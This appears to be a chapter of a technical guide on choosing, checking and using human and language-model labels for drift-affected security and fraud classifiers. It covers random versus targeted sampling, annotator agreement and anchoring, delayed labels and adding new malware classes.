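A drift detector flags items that look unlike the training data, so it could help choose which items people should label. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, tested this on network traffic from 21 types of smart-home device. Their classifier identified the type of device behind each connection, which helps network operators find vulnerable equipment. The drift detector flagged a connection if any of 22 measurements, such as packet size or timing, was unusual for the device type the classifier had predicted.

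Every week for two years, the researchers added the connections that the drift detector flagged, with their true labels, to the training data and retrained both systems. They labelled 2.66% of 3.4 million connections this way, and F1 averaged 0.917. When they instead labelled the same number of randomly chosen connections each week, F1 averaged 0.965, close to the result of labelling everything.

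Retraining on the flagged connections worked less well than retraining on random ones, partly because the flagged connections covered only some of the new behaviour. In the week from 30 July 2022, F1 for one smart speaker, the Google Nest Mini, fell from 0.938 to 0.446. After retraining on the flagged connections, it fell further the following week, to 0.389. The flagged connections were concentrated in one part of the speaker's new behaviour, while the random ones were spread across it.

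The shortage then worsened with each retraining, because the drift detector treated more behaviour as normal and flagged fewer connections for labelling. The behaviour it had missed remained unlabelled. With random selection, the detector kept flagging more, and the researchers labelled 10.15% of all connections, almost four times as many. Some of the advantage of random selection must therefore come from the extra labels.

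Comparing methods is more informative when each uses the same number of labels. With 0.1% of connections labelled, or about 33 a week, random selection reached an F1 of 0.897, and selecting the connections the classifier was least confident about reached 0.885. Azizi and colleagues did not test labelling this few of the flagged connections, so nobody knows whether that would have beaten random selection.

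The drift detector can also be used to decide how many randomly chosen connections to label each week. Labelling more in weeks with many flags and fewer in weeks with few gave an F1 of 0.893 with 17% fewer labels. The drop in F1 is within the variation between random draws. But labelling the same total at a constant weekly rate might have done just as well, and this was not tested.

Random sampling probably did well here because the new behaviour was common. A speaker with new software produces new traffic all day, so even a small sample includes some. An attack that makes up 0.3% of the stream is much harder to find with random sampling.

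### Learning when to ask

A system can learn from experience when to request a label, instead of applying a fixed rule. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The policy could classify each Android app as harmless or malicious, or reject it and pass it to an analyst.

A correct answer earns a reward of R and a wrong one costs R. The value of R is ten times higher for malware, because malware is rare, and it grows with the age of the training data so that recent apps count more. For a rejection, the reward depends on what the policy would otherwise have answered, and c is a fixed cost:

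- If the answer would have been right, the reward is −c − 10R.
- If the answer would have been wrong, the reward is −c + 0.1R.

The policy therefore receives a large penalty for needless label requests and only a small reward for useful ones. If its first answer would have been wrong, rejecting the app to request a label earns at most 0.1R, while giving the opposite answer earns R. If its first answer would have been right, rejecting the app brings a penalty of at least 10R, while giving the opposite answer brings a penalty of R. Rejecting is worse than giving the opposite answer in both cases, so a policy that maximised its reward perfectly would never ask for a label.

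The trained policies did request labels. When the system retrained on the rejected apps, the number of requests ranged from about 3 to 947 a month, depending on the dataset, the features and the cost. With this retraining, the system beat the best of three standard detectors in 10 of 12 settings. The largest gains, of 31 to 42 points in average F1, came in a setting where those detectors scored below 30%. McFadden and colleagues did not compare the policy with the contrastive method.

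On apps from 2014 to 2018 with a large set of features, the policy requested only 3 to 16 labels a month and did no better than the standard detectors. Adding uncertain apps to its requests, up to a fixed budget, raised its average F1 from 54–62% to 68–75%. With 400 labels a month, however, a standard detector still scored 7 to 11 points higher. A team that lets a policy choose which examples to label should at least set the number of labels itself.

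### Letting people choose

Operators could also pick the items themselves. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Fast Land Cover Mapping* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on aerial photographs. The researchers trained a model on data from Maryland to label each pixel as water, forest, field or hard surface such as road, and wanted to adapt it to four areas in New York State.

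They began with algorithms. After retraining the last two layers of the network on 400 labelled pixels, the results were:

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 72.5% |
| Entropy | 73.1% |
| Random pixels that the model got wrong | 78.1% |
| Random | 82.5% |
| Margin | 83.4% |

Selecting examples by margin barely beat selecting them at random, and selecting by entropy hardly improved on using no labels at all. Retraining the model only on its own mistakes did worse than retraining it on randomly chosen pixels. A set of mistakes includes no examples that the model already classifies correctly, so retraining on it can probably spoil correct answers. A team that retrains only on missed attacks and false alarms runs the same risk.

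The researchers then recruited 50 people online. Each had 15 minutes per area to look at the model's map, correct pixels of their choice, retrain the model with a click and look again. For comparison, the researchers simulated someone labelling random pixels for 15 minutes, at three seconds each. The people who chose their own pixels were ahead within three minutes.

The published average overstates how well the human choosers did, because it covers only the better half of them. Skill did seem to persist, since 17 of the 25 best performers in the second task were also among the best 25 in the third. The experiment shows that good human choosers can beat random selection, but not that they beat the best algorithm, because Robinson and colleagues did not run margin or entropy selection in the live test.

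People also had an advantage that many operators lack, because anyone can scan a map and see at once that the model has mistaken a car park for a lake. A sonar operator can scan a mosaic of the seabed in the same way, and a moderator can search posts for a new slur. But a malware analyst can't scan 98,000 apps for the one that looks wrong. For such data, people can contribute leads, such as a report of a new scam, and leave the search for matching items to software.

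### Splitting the budget

None of these experiments varied the split between targeted and random labels, so a team has to use its own judgment to set the ratio. If the team mostly expects changes that affect many items, such as software updates or a new seabed, the device study supports giving random labels most of the budget. If it is more worried about rare attacks, targeted selection will usually find more of them per label. But targeted selection finds only attacks that look doubtful or unfamiliar, so some labels should still be random to look for the others.

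Suppose the detector misses all 300 items of a new attack with high confidence, so that they sit among about 98,400 unflagged items. The chance that at least one of them receives a label depends on the size of the random share:

| Random labels a month | Found within one month | Found within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 37% |
| 150 | 37% | 75% |
| 250 | 53% | 90% |
| 500 | 78% | 99% |

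One hit may be enough if the operator recognises it. The team can then have operators label the items most similar to it, which is far more efficient than continuing to sample at random.

With 500 labels, a reasonable start would be 150 random items, 200 with scores just below the threshold and 150 unfamiliar ones, with a limit on how many may come from any one cluster. In the month of the new attack, the 200 items near the threshold would include about six misses, and the 150 random items would include 0.5 on average. Random items are still worth labeling because they can reveal an attack that the other rules would never select. If they repeatedly include kinds of misses that the targeted items lack, the random share is too small.

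The random labels can also serve as the audit of missed attacks. An estimate of the 310 misses from one month's 150 random labels would have a typical error of about 450, which makes it useless, but combining three months of labels would reduce the error to about 260. The targeted labels can't replace them in the audit because most items have no chance of being selected for targeted labeling.

Attackers are another reason to keep a random share. Chen, Ding and Wagner warn that an attacker could design apps to get a high pseudo-loss, so that analysts label them. Even with correct labels, such apps could shift the detector's boundary and let other malware through. A random draw is harder to manipulate because an attacker would have to supply half of the unflagged stream to make up half of the randomly chosen apps.

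## Getting reliable labels from operators

Operators make mistakes, some labels arrive months late, and most items are never labeled, but the rules for choosing items all assume that the right labels arrive in time. Retraining on wrong labels teaches the detector to repeat the operators' mistakes.

### What operators see and what they can answer

Operators need enough evidence to label a case, and the kind of evidence depends on the field. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), investigators see the details of a payment and its fraud score, then phone the cardholder to check. Malware analysts usually have nobody to ask, so they run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does, and read the report.

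In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) turned the task into an online game. The players, 38 experts and 72 novices, judged 20 Windows programs and spent points on each part of the sandbox report they opened. Experts most often opened the network traffic and the antivirus verdicts. They used more evidence on harmless programs, because an analyst has to rule out every sign of malicious behavior before calling one harmless.

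A labelling screen can also show how an item compares with others. *Towards Rapid Interactive Machine Learning* (Arendt, Saldanha and colleagues, 2019) describes a screen with one row of items for each group. Each row shows an item that the operator has already labelled, a borderline item and up to five typical ones. Operators label an item by dragging it into a row and can start a new group with a double click. People labelled more accurately with this screen than with an equivalent active learning setup.

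The screen also determines which answers operators can give:

| Answer | Example | What the team gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full label | "Ransomware, unknown family" | The most information, but at the highest cost |
| Right or wrong | "The detector's answer is wrong" | A quick answer, which amounts to a full label only if there are two classes |
| Rule or feature | "Payments on two continents within an hour are suspicious" | One answer that covers many items |
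| Unknown | "The report doesn't show enough to tell" | Fewer guesses in the training data |

Fraud investigators already write rules like the one in the table. *PyTAIL* (2022) presents software that suggests rules and word lists alongside the posts to label, and people accept, reject or change the suggestions. But a rule covers only tricks somebody has already noticed.

Answering "unknown" lets the team collect the difficult cases and work on them separately, as *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends. But operators won't mark every guess as "unknown". About half of the experts in the malware game made more mistakes than the number of programs they said they were unsure about.

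Written guidelines should define each label and settle borderline cases, such as whether adware counts as malicious. Operators also need worked examples and some practice on items with known answers, because displaying the rules isn't enough. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and 77% of those from the wrong table cell, but just 31% of the errors that they could spot only by applying the rules for a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The team should also record which version of the guidelines each label followed, so that it knows what to relabel after a policy change.

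### How many items operators can label

The estimate of 80 malware samples a day, mentioned earlier, comes from *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), in which Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues gave a simulated system a budget of 80 reviews a day. They didn't time any analysts, so the number is a planning figure at best. *TESSERACT* (2018) cites it as an estimate of what an average company can label, and *CITADEL*, by Haque and colleagues, cites it as what human analysts can review.

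One analyst labeling 80 items a day would need 21 working days, or about a month, to get through the 1,680 alerts in the running example. The 500 unflagged items would take about six more days.

Actual labeling speeds vary widely with the question. The experts in the malware game took 29 minutes to label 20 programs, or 87 seconds each, and got only 80% of them right. At that speed, 1,680 alerts would take 41 hours. Analysts at the security company Verisign spent more than ten hours on the average unfamiliar sample because customers had ordered detailed reports, according to *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019).

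A team can combine the two by giving every alert a quick verdict and fully analysing a few examples of anything new. Fully analysing all 60 new attacks among the alerts would take 600 hours. Analysing three would take 30 hours, and operators might learn enough from them to recognise the rest.

The first labels also bring the largest gains per label. Without reviews, Miller and colleagues' detector caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With ten reviews a day it caught 77%, and with 80 it caught 89%. On average, the first ten daily reviews added about half a percentage point each, and the next 70 added about a sixth of a point each.

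Labelling speed also depends on which items are chosen. In *Human-Machine Co-Boosted Bug Report Identification with Mutualistic Neural Active Learning* (2026), developers took 128 minutes to label 300 randomly chosen bug reports, but 40 minutes to label 300 chosen by the paper's new selection method. Some of the developers rated every report the method gave them as easy to read or identify. Uncertainty sampling could well have the opposite effect, since items that the detector classifies with low confidence may also be hard for people to label, so it is safer to set the labelling budget in hours than in items.

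### Second opinions and agreement

The usual way to check labels, as *DebtFree* (2022) describes it, is to have several people label the same items, measure how well they agree, and have a skilled third person settle disagreements. One team using this method took 175 hours to label 22,500 software changes as buggy or not, which is 28 seconds per change, including the cross-checking.

The standard measure for two people is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Suppose two operators label the same 100 items, agree on 85, and each call 30% of the items harmful. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "harmful" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items and "harmless" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

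kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 85% is misleadingly high because most of the agreement is on harmless items. When one operator labels an item harmful, the other agrees only 75% of the time.

Kappa is hard to interpret when harmful items are rare. If two operators agree on 99% of items and each call 1% harmful, kappa is only 0.49. It makes more sense to measure agreement on the alerts, where harmful items are common, and then read through the disagreements, which often show where the guidelines are unclear. The second operator should not see the first one's label. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* warns that reviewers have biases too and may let errors through or judge good labels too harshly.

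Labelling everything twice would halve the team's capacity, so second opinions should go where mistakes do the most damage, such as the audit of unflagged items. Suppose an operator recognises 80% of attacks and wrongly calls 5% of harmless items harmful. In a random sample of 500 unflagged items, which contains 1.6 attacks on average, they would report about one real attack and 25 false ones. The team would then estimate that the detector had missed more than 5,000 attacks, when the true number is 310. If a second operator with the same error rates independently checked everything the first called harmful, about one real attack and one false one would remain, and the team could fully analyse both.

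Labelling mistakes do less harm in training than in an audit. Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless programs. With 80 of these reviews a day, the detector caught 82% of malware, compared with 89% when the reviews were perfect. But the simulated mistakes were random, while real operators tend to get the same items wrong. More than 60% of the experts in the malware game misjudged the same three programs: a virus that infects other files, a component of a video game and a tool for keyboard shortcuts. A majority vote would have given all three the wrong label, so whoever settles a difficult case should collect new evidence and not just count votes.

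Miller and colleagues also assumed that reviewers mistake malware for harmless software more often than the reverse. The experts in the game erred more often on harmless programs, misjudging 26% of them and about 15% of the malicious ones. Several of the programs were deliberately tricky, so these percentages don't carry over to ordinary alerts, but a team shouldn't assume that false alarms are easier to label than malware.

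### When operators follow the detector's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect known as anchoring. Showing operators the detector's answer and letting them correct it seems efficient, but it may bias their labels toward that answer.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a language model's suggestions affects people's labels. They had 410 online workers mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote without help, and other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggestions first. The majority chose 40% of the suggested labels when working without help, and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time either, although this may be partly because these groups had to answer an extra question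 about how helpful the suggestions were.

The labels then inflated the model's score. GPT-4's answers had an F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels, but the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A team that shows operators the detector's answers and then tests the detector on their labels has the same problem. Agreement between operators won't reveal it, because seeing the same suggestions pushes them toward the same labels. When the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance, the share of suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%.

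Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, and anchoring may do less harm where an answer is clearly right or wrong. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues had people mark the grammatical structure of sentences. Starting from an accurate program's output made them faster and more consistent, with no loss of quality.

Experience probably also helps. In the malware game, five antivirus products wrongly flagged a harmless disk-usage viewer. Among players who looked at those verdicts, 82% of the experts but only 32% of the novices judged the program correctly. Another program was malicious, but the antivirus results showed no detections. Among players who saw those results, all 28 experts and 80% of the novices judged it correctly.

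Good suggestions can save time on ordinary items, but they are dangerous when the detector confidently calls a new attack harmless, because that is when the team most needs an independent label. Suppose that seeing the answer "harmless" makes operators overlook a quarter of the attacks the detector missed in an audit. The estimate of missed attacks then falls from 310 to about 230, and recall appears to be 75% when it is really 69%.

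The simplest remedy is to hide the detector's answer until the operator has given one, at least for labels the team will use in audits and tests. But operators working through a queue of alerts still know that the detector flagged every item. Mixing the 500 unflagged items into the queue of 1,680 alerts, without marking them, weakens that hint.

Disagreeing with the detector should also take no more effort than agreeing. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but their overall accuracy barely differed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). A team looking for missed attacks cares more about the errors that get through. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, while a bonus for the best-performing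 tenth made no difference.

### Labels that arrive late

Some of the best labels come from events after the decision, such as a customer disputing a payment, but they can arrive late. In a real system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. Malware labels take longer because antivirus verdicts on a new file fluctuate and settle only after several months, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020).

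A delay in getting labels does little harm to a performance estimate if the delay doesn't depend on the label or the detector's decision. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes the estimate in that case as merely lagged, so with a one-month delay the team sees last month's performance instead of this month's. In fraud detection, the delay does depend on the label, because a fraudulent payment looks genuine until somebody complains.

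Suppose the 310 missed attacks in the running example come to light as slowly as the card frauds, and the team checks for each one a day after it happens. It would know of only 93. Recall would appear to be 690 / 783, or 88%, close to the usual 90%, so the team would not notice the new attack. Retraining at that point would also add the other 217 missed attacks to the training data labeled as harmless.

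Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how a card company gets its labels. Investigators label a small number of payments soon after they occur. For the rest, the company relies on customers' disputes and, after a set period such as a month, counts every undisputed payment as genuine. It therefore has far fewer recent labels than old ones. If the team pools them, the old labels can outweigh the evidence of a new kind of fraud.

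Their remedy is to train one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then combine the two scores. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) tested this on two sets of real payments in an earlier paper with the same main title, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Keeping the two kinds of label apart gave substantially more precise alerts than pooling them. They attribute the gain to a faster reaction to change, and further tests with artificially added changes supported this.

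Late labels can also distort tests of a detector on past data. When Miller and colleagues trained their detector only on antivirus verdicts that existed at the time, it caught 72% of malware. It appeared to catch 91% when they trained it on verdicts from months later, but no team could have achieved this in practice because those verdicts did not exist yet. A team should record when each label arrived and train its test versions only on labels that were available by the date being simulated. It should still score those versions against the later verdicts, which are more often right.

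### Items that never get a correct label

If operators review only alerts, they label 60 of the 300 new attacks in the running example. The other 240 stay unlabeled, however long the operators wait, unless a victim complains. Fraud investigators do slightly better because they check all the recent payments on a suspicious card, including those that raised no alert.

If the team treats all unreviewed items as harmless, as the card company does with undisputed payments, the training data will contain 60 new attacks labelled harmful and 240 labelled harmless. The retrained detector would learn that an item of this type is probably harmless. Leaving out the unreviewed items avoids that mistake, but a detector trained on alerts alone would greatly overestimate how common attacks are, because 41% of alerts are harmful compared with 1% of the whole stream. Adding a random sample of unflagged items,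 weighted as in the audit, corrects both problems on average, though the sample will contain few of the new attacks.

Random audits use up the same hours as the alerts. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, worked out what they buy in a system that approves low-scoring payments automatically. Deng first proved that past labels alone cannot guarantee anything about today's error rate. The labels that haven't arrived yet could all be right or all be wrong, and the data so far would look the same. The team therefore has to state how quickly it thinks the error rate could rise, and add an allowance for the age of its evidence:

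highest plausible error rate in the audits + assumed rise per month × average age of the audits in months

Suppose a bank tolerates fraud in up to 1% of its automatic approvals. Its audits, which are two months old on average, show a fraud rate of at most 0.7%. The bank assumes the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month, so the current rate is at most 0.9% and automatic approval can continue. If the audits were four months old, the limit would be 1.1% and the payments would go back to analysts.

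Deng simulated such audits on three collections of financial data, assuming no rise. The system decided 84%, 67% and 81% of cases automatically, but analysts still reviewed 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases because they also audited some of the automatic decisions. Too few audits delayed the start of automation, while too many took more work than the automation saved.

Acting on an alert can also change the outcome that later serves as the label. Suppose a hospital's model issues an alert that a patient is about to deteriorate, and doctors treat the patient, who recovers. The record shows no deterioration, so the alert looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on many such records would learn to ignore signs that correctly indicated risk.

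The same thing would happen in the running example if the team blocked the 690 attacks it caught and then labelled items by the damage they did, because all 690 would be labelled harmless. The team should instead label each item by what the operator found before anyone acted, and record every action taken. In a hospital, nobody can know what would have happened without treatment, so records of treated patients need separate handling.

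Hostile users can also plant misleading examples in the data used for retraining, so a team should know where its examples come from.

### How giving feedback affects trust

Labelling can change what operators think of the detector. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested this with 153 participants in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. The participants looked at 90 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. Some only said whether each result was right. The others also corrected the mistakes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections. The researchers had prepared all the results by hand. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

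The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to rise when the system improved. They suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort and makes the mistake easier to remember. The session lasted about 14 minutes and the participants were online workers, so the effect on professionals who use the same detector for years could differ.

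Operators may also underestimate a detector because the alerts they review are an unrepresentative sample of its work. In the month of the new attack, 59% of those alerts are false alarms, although the detector classifies 98.7% of all items correctly. Operators who distrust the detector can end up ignoring good alerts in live decisions. After each retraining, the team could show operators the audited recall and false positive rate of the old and new versions, along with some examples that the detector now gets right because of their labels.

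### Language models as labellers

A language model could label items that operators never reach. Suppose it labels all 98,320 unflagged items in the running example, correctly flagging 80% of the missed attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless items. It would flag 248 attacks and 980 harmless items. Operators would need about 15 days to check them at 80 a day, but a random sample of the same size would contain only about four attacks. The language model would act as a second detector, and its value would depend on whether it caught attacks that the first one missed.

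Published comparisons of language models with people give reason for caution. GPT-4 achieved an F1 of 0.47 against unaided people, although people often disagreed with each other on that task and current models are much stronger. A more lasting concern is that models can share mistakes. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the human majority, so a second language model is a poor substitute for a second person's opinion.

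Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared language models with human labellers on four tasks. They found no substantial difference in how closely the models agreed with different demographic groups. Agreement depended far more on the choice of model, the wording of the instructions, and how much people disagreed among themselves. If operators disagree about what a guideline means, using a language model won't resolve the disagreement.

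Language models are prone to anchoring too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared pairs of summaries, both written by the same language model. When a label attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method, between 29% and 51% of the models' probability moved towards the choice the label favoured. One of the prompting methods tested made the effect stronger in every model. A language model that labels items for retraining should therefore not see the detector's score.

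New classes are a separate difficulty. If the instructions contain a fixed list of categories, the model has to label a new kind of scam as an old one. An extra option, "none of these", at least lets the model separate unfamiliar items, which operators can then review. Schroeder and colleagues used a fixed list and compared the models with online workers, so their results can't show whether a language model would match an expert on a type of attack that the instructions don't mention.

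A team can check a language model's labels against people's labels on its own data. For *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people labelled 500 social media posts under the same instructions as the language models, so the two sets of labels could be compared. The researchers drew a stratified sample, taking a set number of posts from each of several groups. For a detector, the groups should include recent attacks, because a model can do well on average and still miss every example of the newest type. The team needs to repeat the check whenever it changes the model or its instructions, or when operators find a new type of attack.

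A language model that makes systematic mistakes can still help with an audit if a few true labels correct its bias, as in the monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues. Those labels have to come from operators who haven't seen the model's answers.

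## Recognising a new class and adding it

Many teams need to know which type of attack they face, not just that an item is harmful, because ransomware calls for a different response from spyware. When an item fits none of their classifier's classes, someone has to notice, decide what it is and add a class for it.

### Why new items end up in old classes

A classifier with several classes usually computes a number z for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

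P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities from softmax always add up to 1, even for an item that resembles none of the known classes. Suppose a classifier trained only on spyware and adware gives an ordinary spyware program a score of 4 for spyware and 1 for adware. The probability of spyware is then 95%. The first ransomware program matches neither class well, so its scores might be 1 and −2. The probability of spyware is again 95%, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *CADE* that such a probability shows whether an item fits one class better than another, but not whether it fits either.

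Open-set recognition gives the classifier a further answer, "none of these". One way to do this is to use the size of the numbers as well as their difference, through a quantity called energy:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The spyware program has an energy of −4.05 and the ransomware program −1.05, so a threshold of −2.5 would reject only the ransomware. However, the classifier is not guaranteed to give small numbers to a new kind of item. In open-world recognition, somebody also labels the rejected items, and the classifier gains a new class.

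### Setting aside unfamiliar items

CADE measures distance instead, using the points that an encoder assigns to items. The encoder learns by contrastive learning, like the one in the Android study. The system then works class by class:

1. Average the points of the training items in class i to get the class average.
2. Measure how far each training item lies from this average, and take the median distance, mᵢ.
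3. Take the median gap between those distances and mᵢ, and multiply it by a constant. The result, MADᵢ (median absolute deviation), describes how much distances vary within the class.
4. For a new item at distance dᵢ from the average, compute |dᵢ − mᵢ| / MADᵢ. If the result is above 3.5 for every class, set the item aside.

The published formula allows larger distances in a loosely packed class than in a compact one. Because it uses an absolute value, it can also set aside an item that lies unusually close to a class average. A team that copies the formula should count only distances above the median.

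To test CADE, Yang and colleagues withheld one of eight Android malware families from training at a time and looked for it among newer samples. CADE's F1 for finding the withheld family averaged 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, the earlier conformal method. They then tried CADE on Windows malware from a security company. With five known families, it found samples from 161 of 165 new ones, with an F1 of 0.97. With 15 known families, F1 fell to 0.87, mainly because some new variants of known families lay even further from their class averages than the new families did.

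These family tests contained only malware, and new families are much rarer in a real stream. Suppose a similar method sets aside 240 of the 300 new attacks in the running example, but also 1% of the other 99,700 items. Only 19% of the 1,237 items set aside would then be new attacks.

### From a pile of items to a named class

Checking 1,237 items at 87 seconds each, the speed of the experts in the malware game, would take 30 hours. Yang and colleagues suggest grouping similar items and showing analysts a few from each group. With 40 groups and three items from each, the first look takes about three hours. The operators can then decide what each group is:

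| Decision | What the items have in common | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New class | Behaviour that no existing class covers and that needs its own response | Name it and label more examples |
| Variant | The behaviour of a known class, in new code or surroundings | Label it with the old name |
| Noise | A fault, such as damaged files, or a subject that doesn't matter | Keep it as an example of what to ignore |

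New variants of a known class are easy to mistake for a new class. When Yang and colleagues held the malware family FakeInstaller out of the training data, CADE also set aside many samples from two known families, because the training data contained few of their variants. Unfamiliar surroundings cause the same mistake. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) notes that motion-triggered wildlife cameras capture new activities and imaging conditions as well as new species.

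Explaining why an item is unusual can help operators decide what to do with it. CADE looks for a small set of features whose values, when swapped for those of a typical member of the nearest class, bring the item close to that class's average. For one sample from the hidden family FakeDoc, it selected 42 of more than a thousand features. Many related to reading and sending text messages, which fits because FakeDoc signs victims up to paid services by text message. Swapping the selected features moved 98% of FakeDoc samples inside the limits of a known class, but only 1% of samples from a hidden network attack, so such explanations won't always be so clear.

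A filter meant to remove irrelevant data can also remove examples of a new class. Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning*, tested this on image collections with known classes, hidden relevant classes and irrelevant images. An earlier method avoided irrelevant images well but was slow to find the hidden classes. Their system, Joda, keeps the images people marked as irrelevant and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. It then filters the unlabelled images with an energy threshold and asks people to label unfamiliar or ambiguous ones from the rest, favouring classes with few labels.

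In eight of ten dataset combinations, almost everything Joda selected for labelling was relevant, and it discovered the hidden classes fastest in all ten. But the irrelevant images came from other collections or were random noise, which makes them easier to filter out than an odd but harmless app would be. The labels came from the datasets, so the experiment didn't test whether people can tell a new class from noise.

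Joda trains on a new class only once the class has a minimum number of labels. Schmidt and colleagues describe this minimum as a stand-in for the annotator's judgment of whether the class matters, and it also avoids training on a very unbalanced set. For a dangerous attack, though, a team may prefer to start training with very few examples.

Software can also propose new classes by itself. In generalized category discovery, the software uses labelled items from old classes to sort unlabelled items into old and new classes. *Generalized Category Discovery in Event-Centric Contexts* (2025) describes methods in which language models compare items and write a description of each group, which could give operators a first draft of a name. The paper also reports that small classes remain a problem. This matters because a new attack usually starts as a small class.

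Published accuracy figures for category discovery can be too high. Discovered groups have no names, so the usual scoring tries every way of pairing groups with true classes and keeps the pairing that gets the most items right. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, show that this can inflate accuracy when some outputs already have names. In their example, the model put 46 items from a new class into an old one and 44 items from the old class into the new one, and got only 12 right. The scoring swapped the two names and counted 90 as correct.

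This inflated the accuracy for new classes by up to 25.63 percentage points on Herbarium 19, a collection of plant specimens. The effect was negligible on collections whose classes are easier to tell apart. The remedy is to keep the old names fixed and match only the new groups. A team needs this rule too, because labelling a new attack as adware is a mistake even if the classifier has grouped it well.

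### Five labels and a new average

A classifier that assigns each item to the nearest class average can add a new class without retraining. Suppose an encoder places items in two dimensions, with the harmless average at (2, 2) and the spyware average at (9, 2). Harmless items have a median distance of 1 from their average and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 0.4, so the distance limit for this class is 1 + 3.5 × 0.4 = 2.4. For spyware, a median of 1.5 and a MAD of 0.5 give a limit of 3.25.

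Five unfamiliar items arrive at (5, 6), (6, 7), (4, 7), (5, 8) and (5, 7). Without a limit on distance, the classifier would call four of them harmless and one spyware. But all five are at least 5 away from both averages, so the system sets them aside. An operator recognises them as ransomware, and their average, (5, 7), becomes the centre of a new class. Other items nearby then change class:

| Item | Distance to harmless | Distance to spyware | Distance to ransomware | Nearest before | Nearest after |
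|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 3.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 | Harmless | Ransomware |
| (7, 6) | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.2 | Spyware | Ransomware |
| (3, 5) | 3.2 | 6.7 | 2.8 | Harmless | Ransomware |
| (3, 3) | 1.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 | Harmless | Harmless |

Some of these changes may be wrong. If the item at (3, 5) is an unusual harmless program, the new class has created a false alarm. With so few examples, a single wrong label can also change how other items are classified. If the operator had labelled this program as ransomware instead of the item at (5, 7), the new average would be (4.6, 6.6), and an item at (3, 4.5) would switch from harmless to ransomware. The most useful items to label next are therefore those about halfway between two averages.

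The new class also needs a distance limit, or items from the next new class will be assigned to it. An item at (5, 14) is closest to ransomware, but it is 7 away from the ransomware average, while all five examples are within 1. However, five examples are too few to set the limit. Four are exactly 1 away from the average and the fifth is on it, so the MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Until more labels arrive, the team could use the limit of a similar class, such as spyware.

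If the encoder puts the ransomware among the harmless items, a new average won't separate them, and the team has to retrain the encoder.

### A new class, a new meaning or a new relation

Adding a class is only one way a list of classes can change. *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) studies hierarchies in which classes can appear, disappear, change, or move under a different parent. In its example, Ann's digital assistant has learned that Dave belongs to the class "boss". If Ann is promoted and Dave becomes a subordinate, the hierarchy changes, but if Dave only moves to another office, the hierarchy stays the same even though the data about him look different. Ann knows which event happened, but the assistant can't reliably tell from the data.

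Their system compares recent examples of each class with older ones. When the two sets differ by more than a threshold, it highlights the affected classes on a diagram of the hierarchy, and the user corrects the diagram by adding or removing arrows. The answer determines what happens to the stored examples. In a malware team, the changes might look like this:

| What changed | Malware example | Stored examples |
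|---|---|---|
| One class looks different | A spyware family appears in new code | Stop using the family's old examples |
| A class disappears | The team stops tracking a family | Delete the class and move its subclasses up a level |
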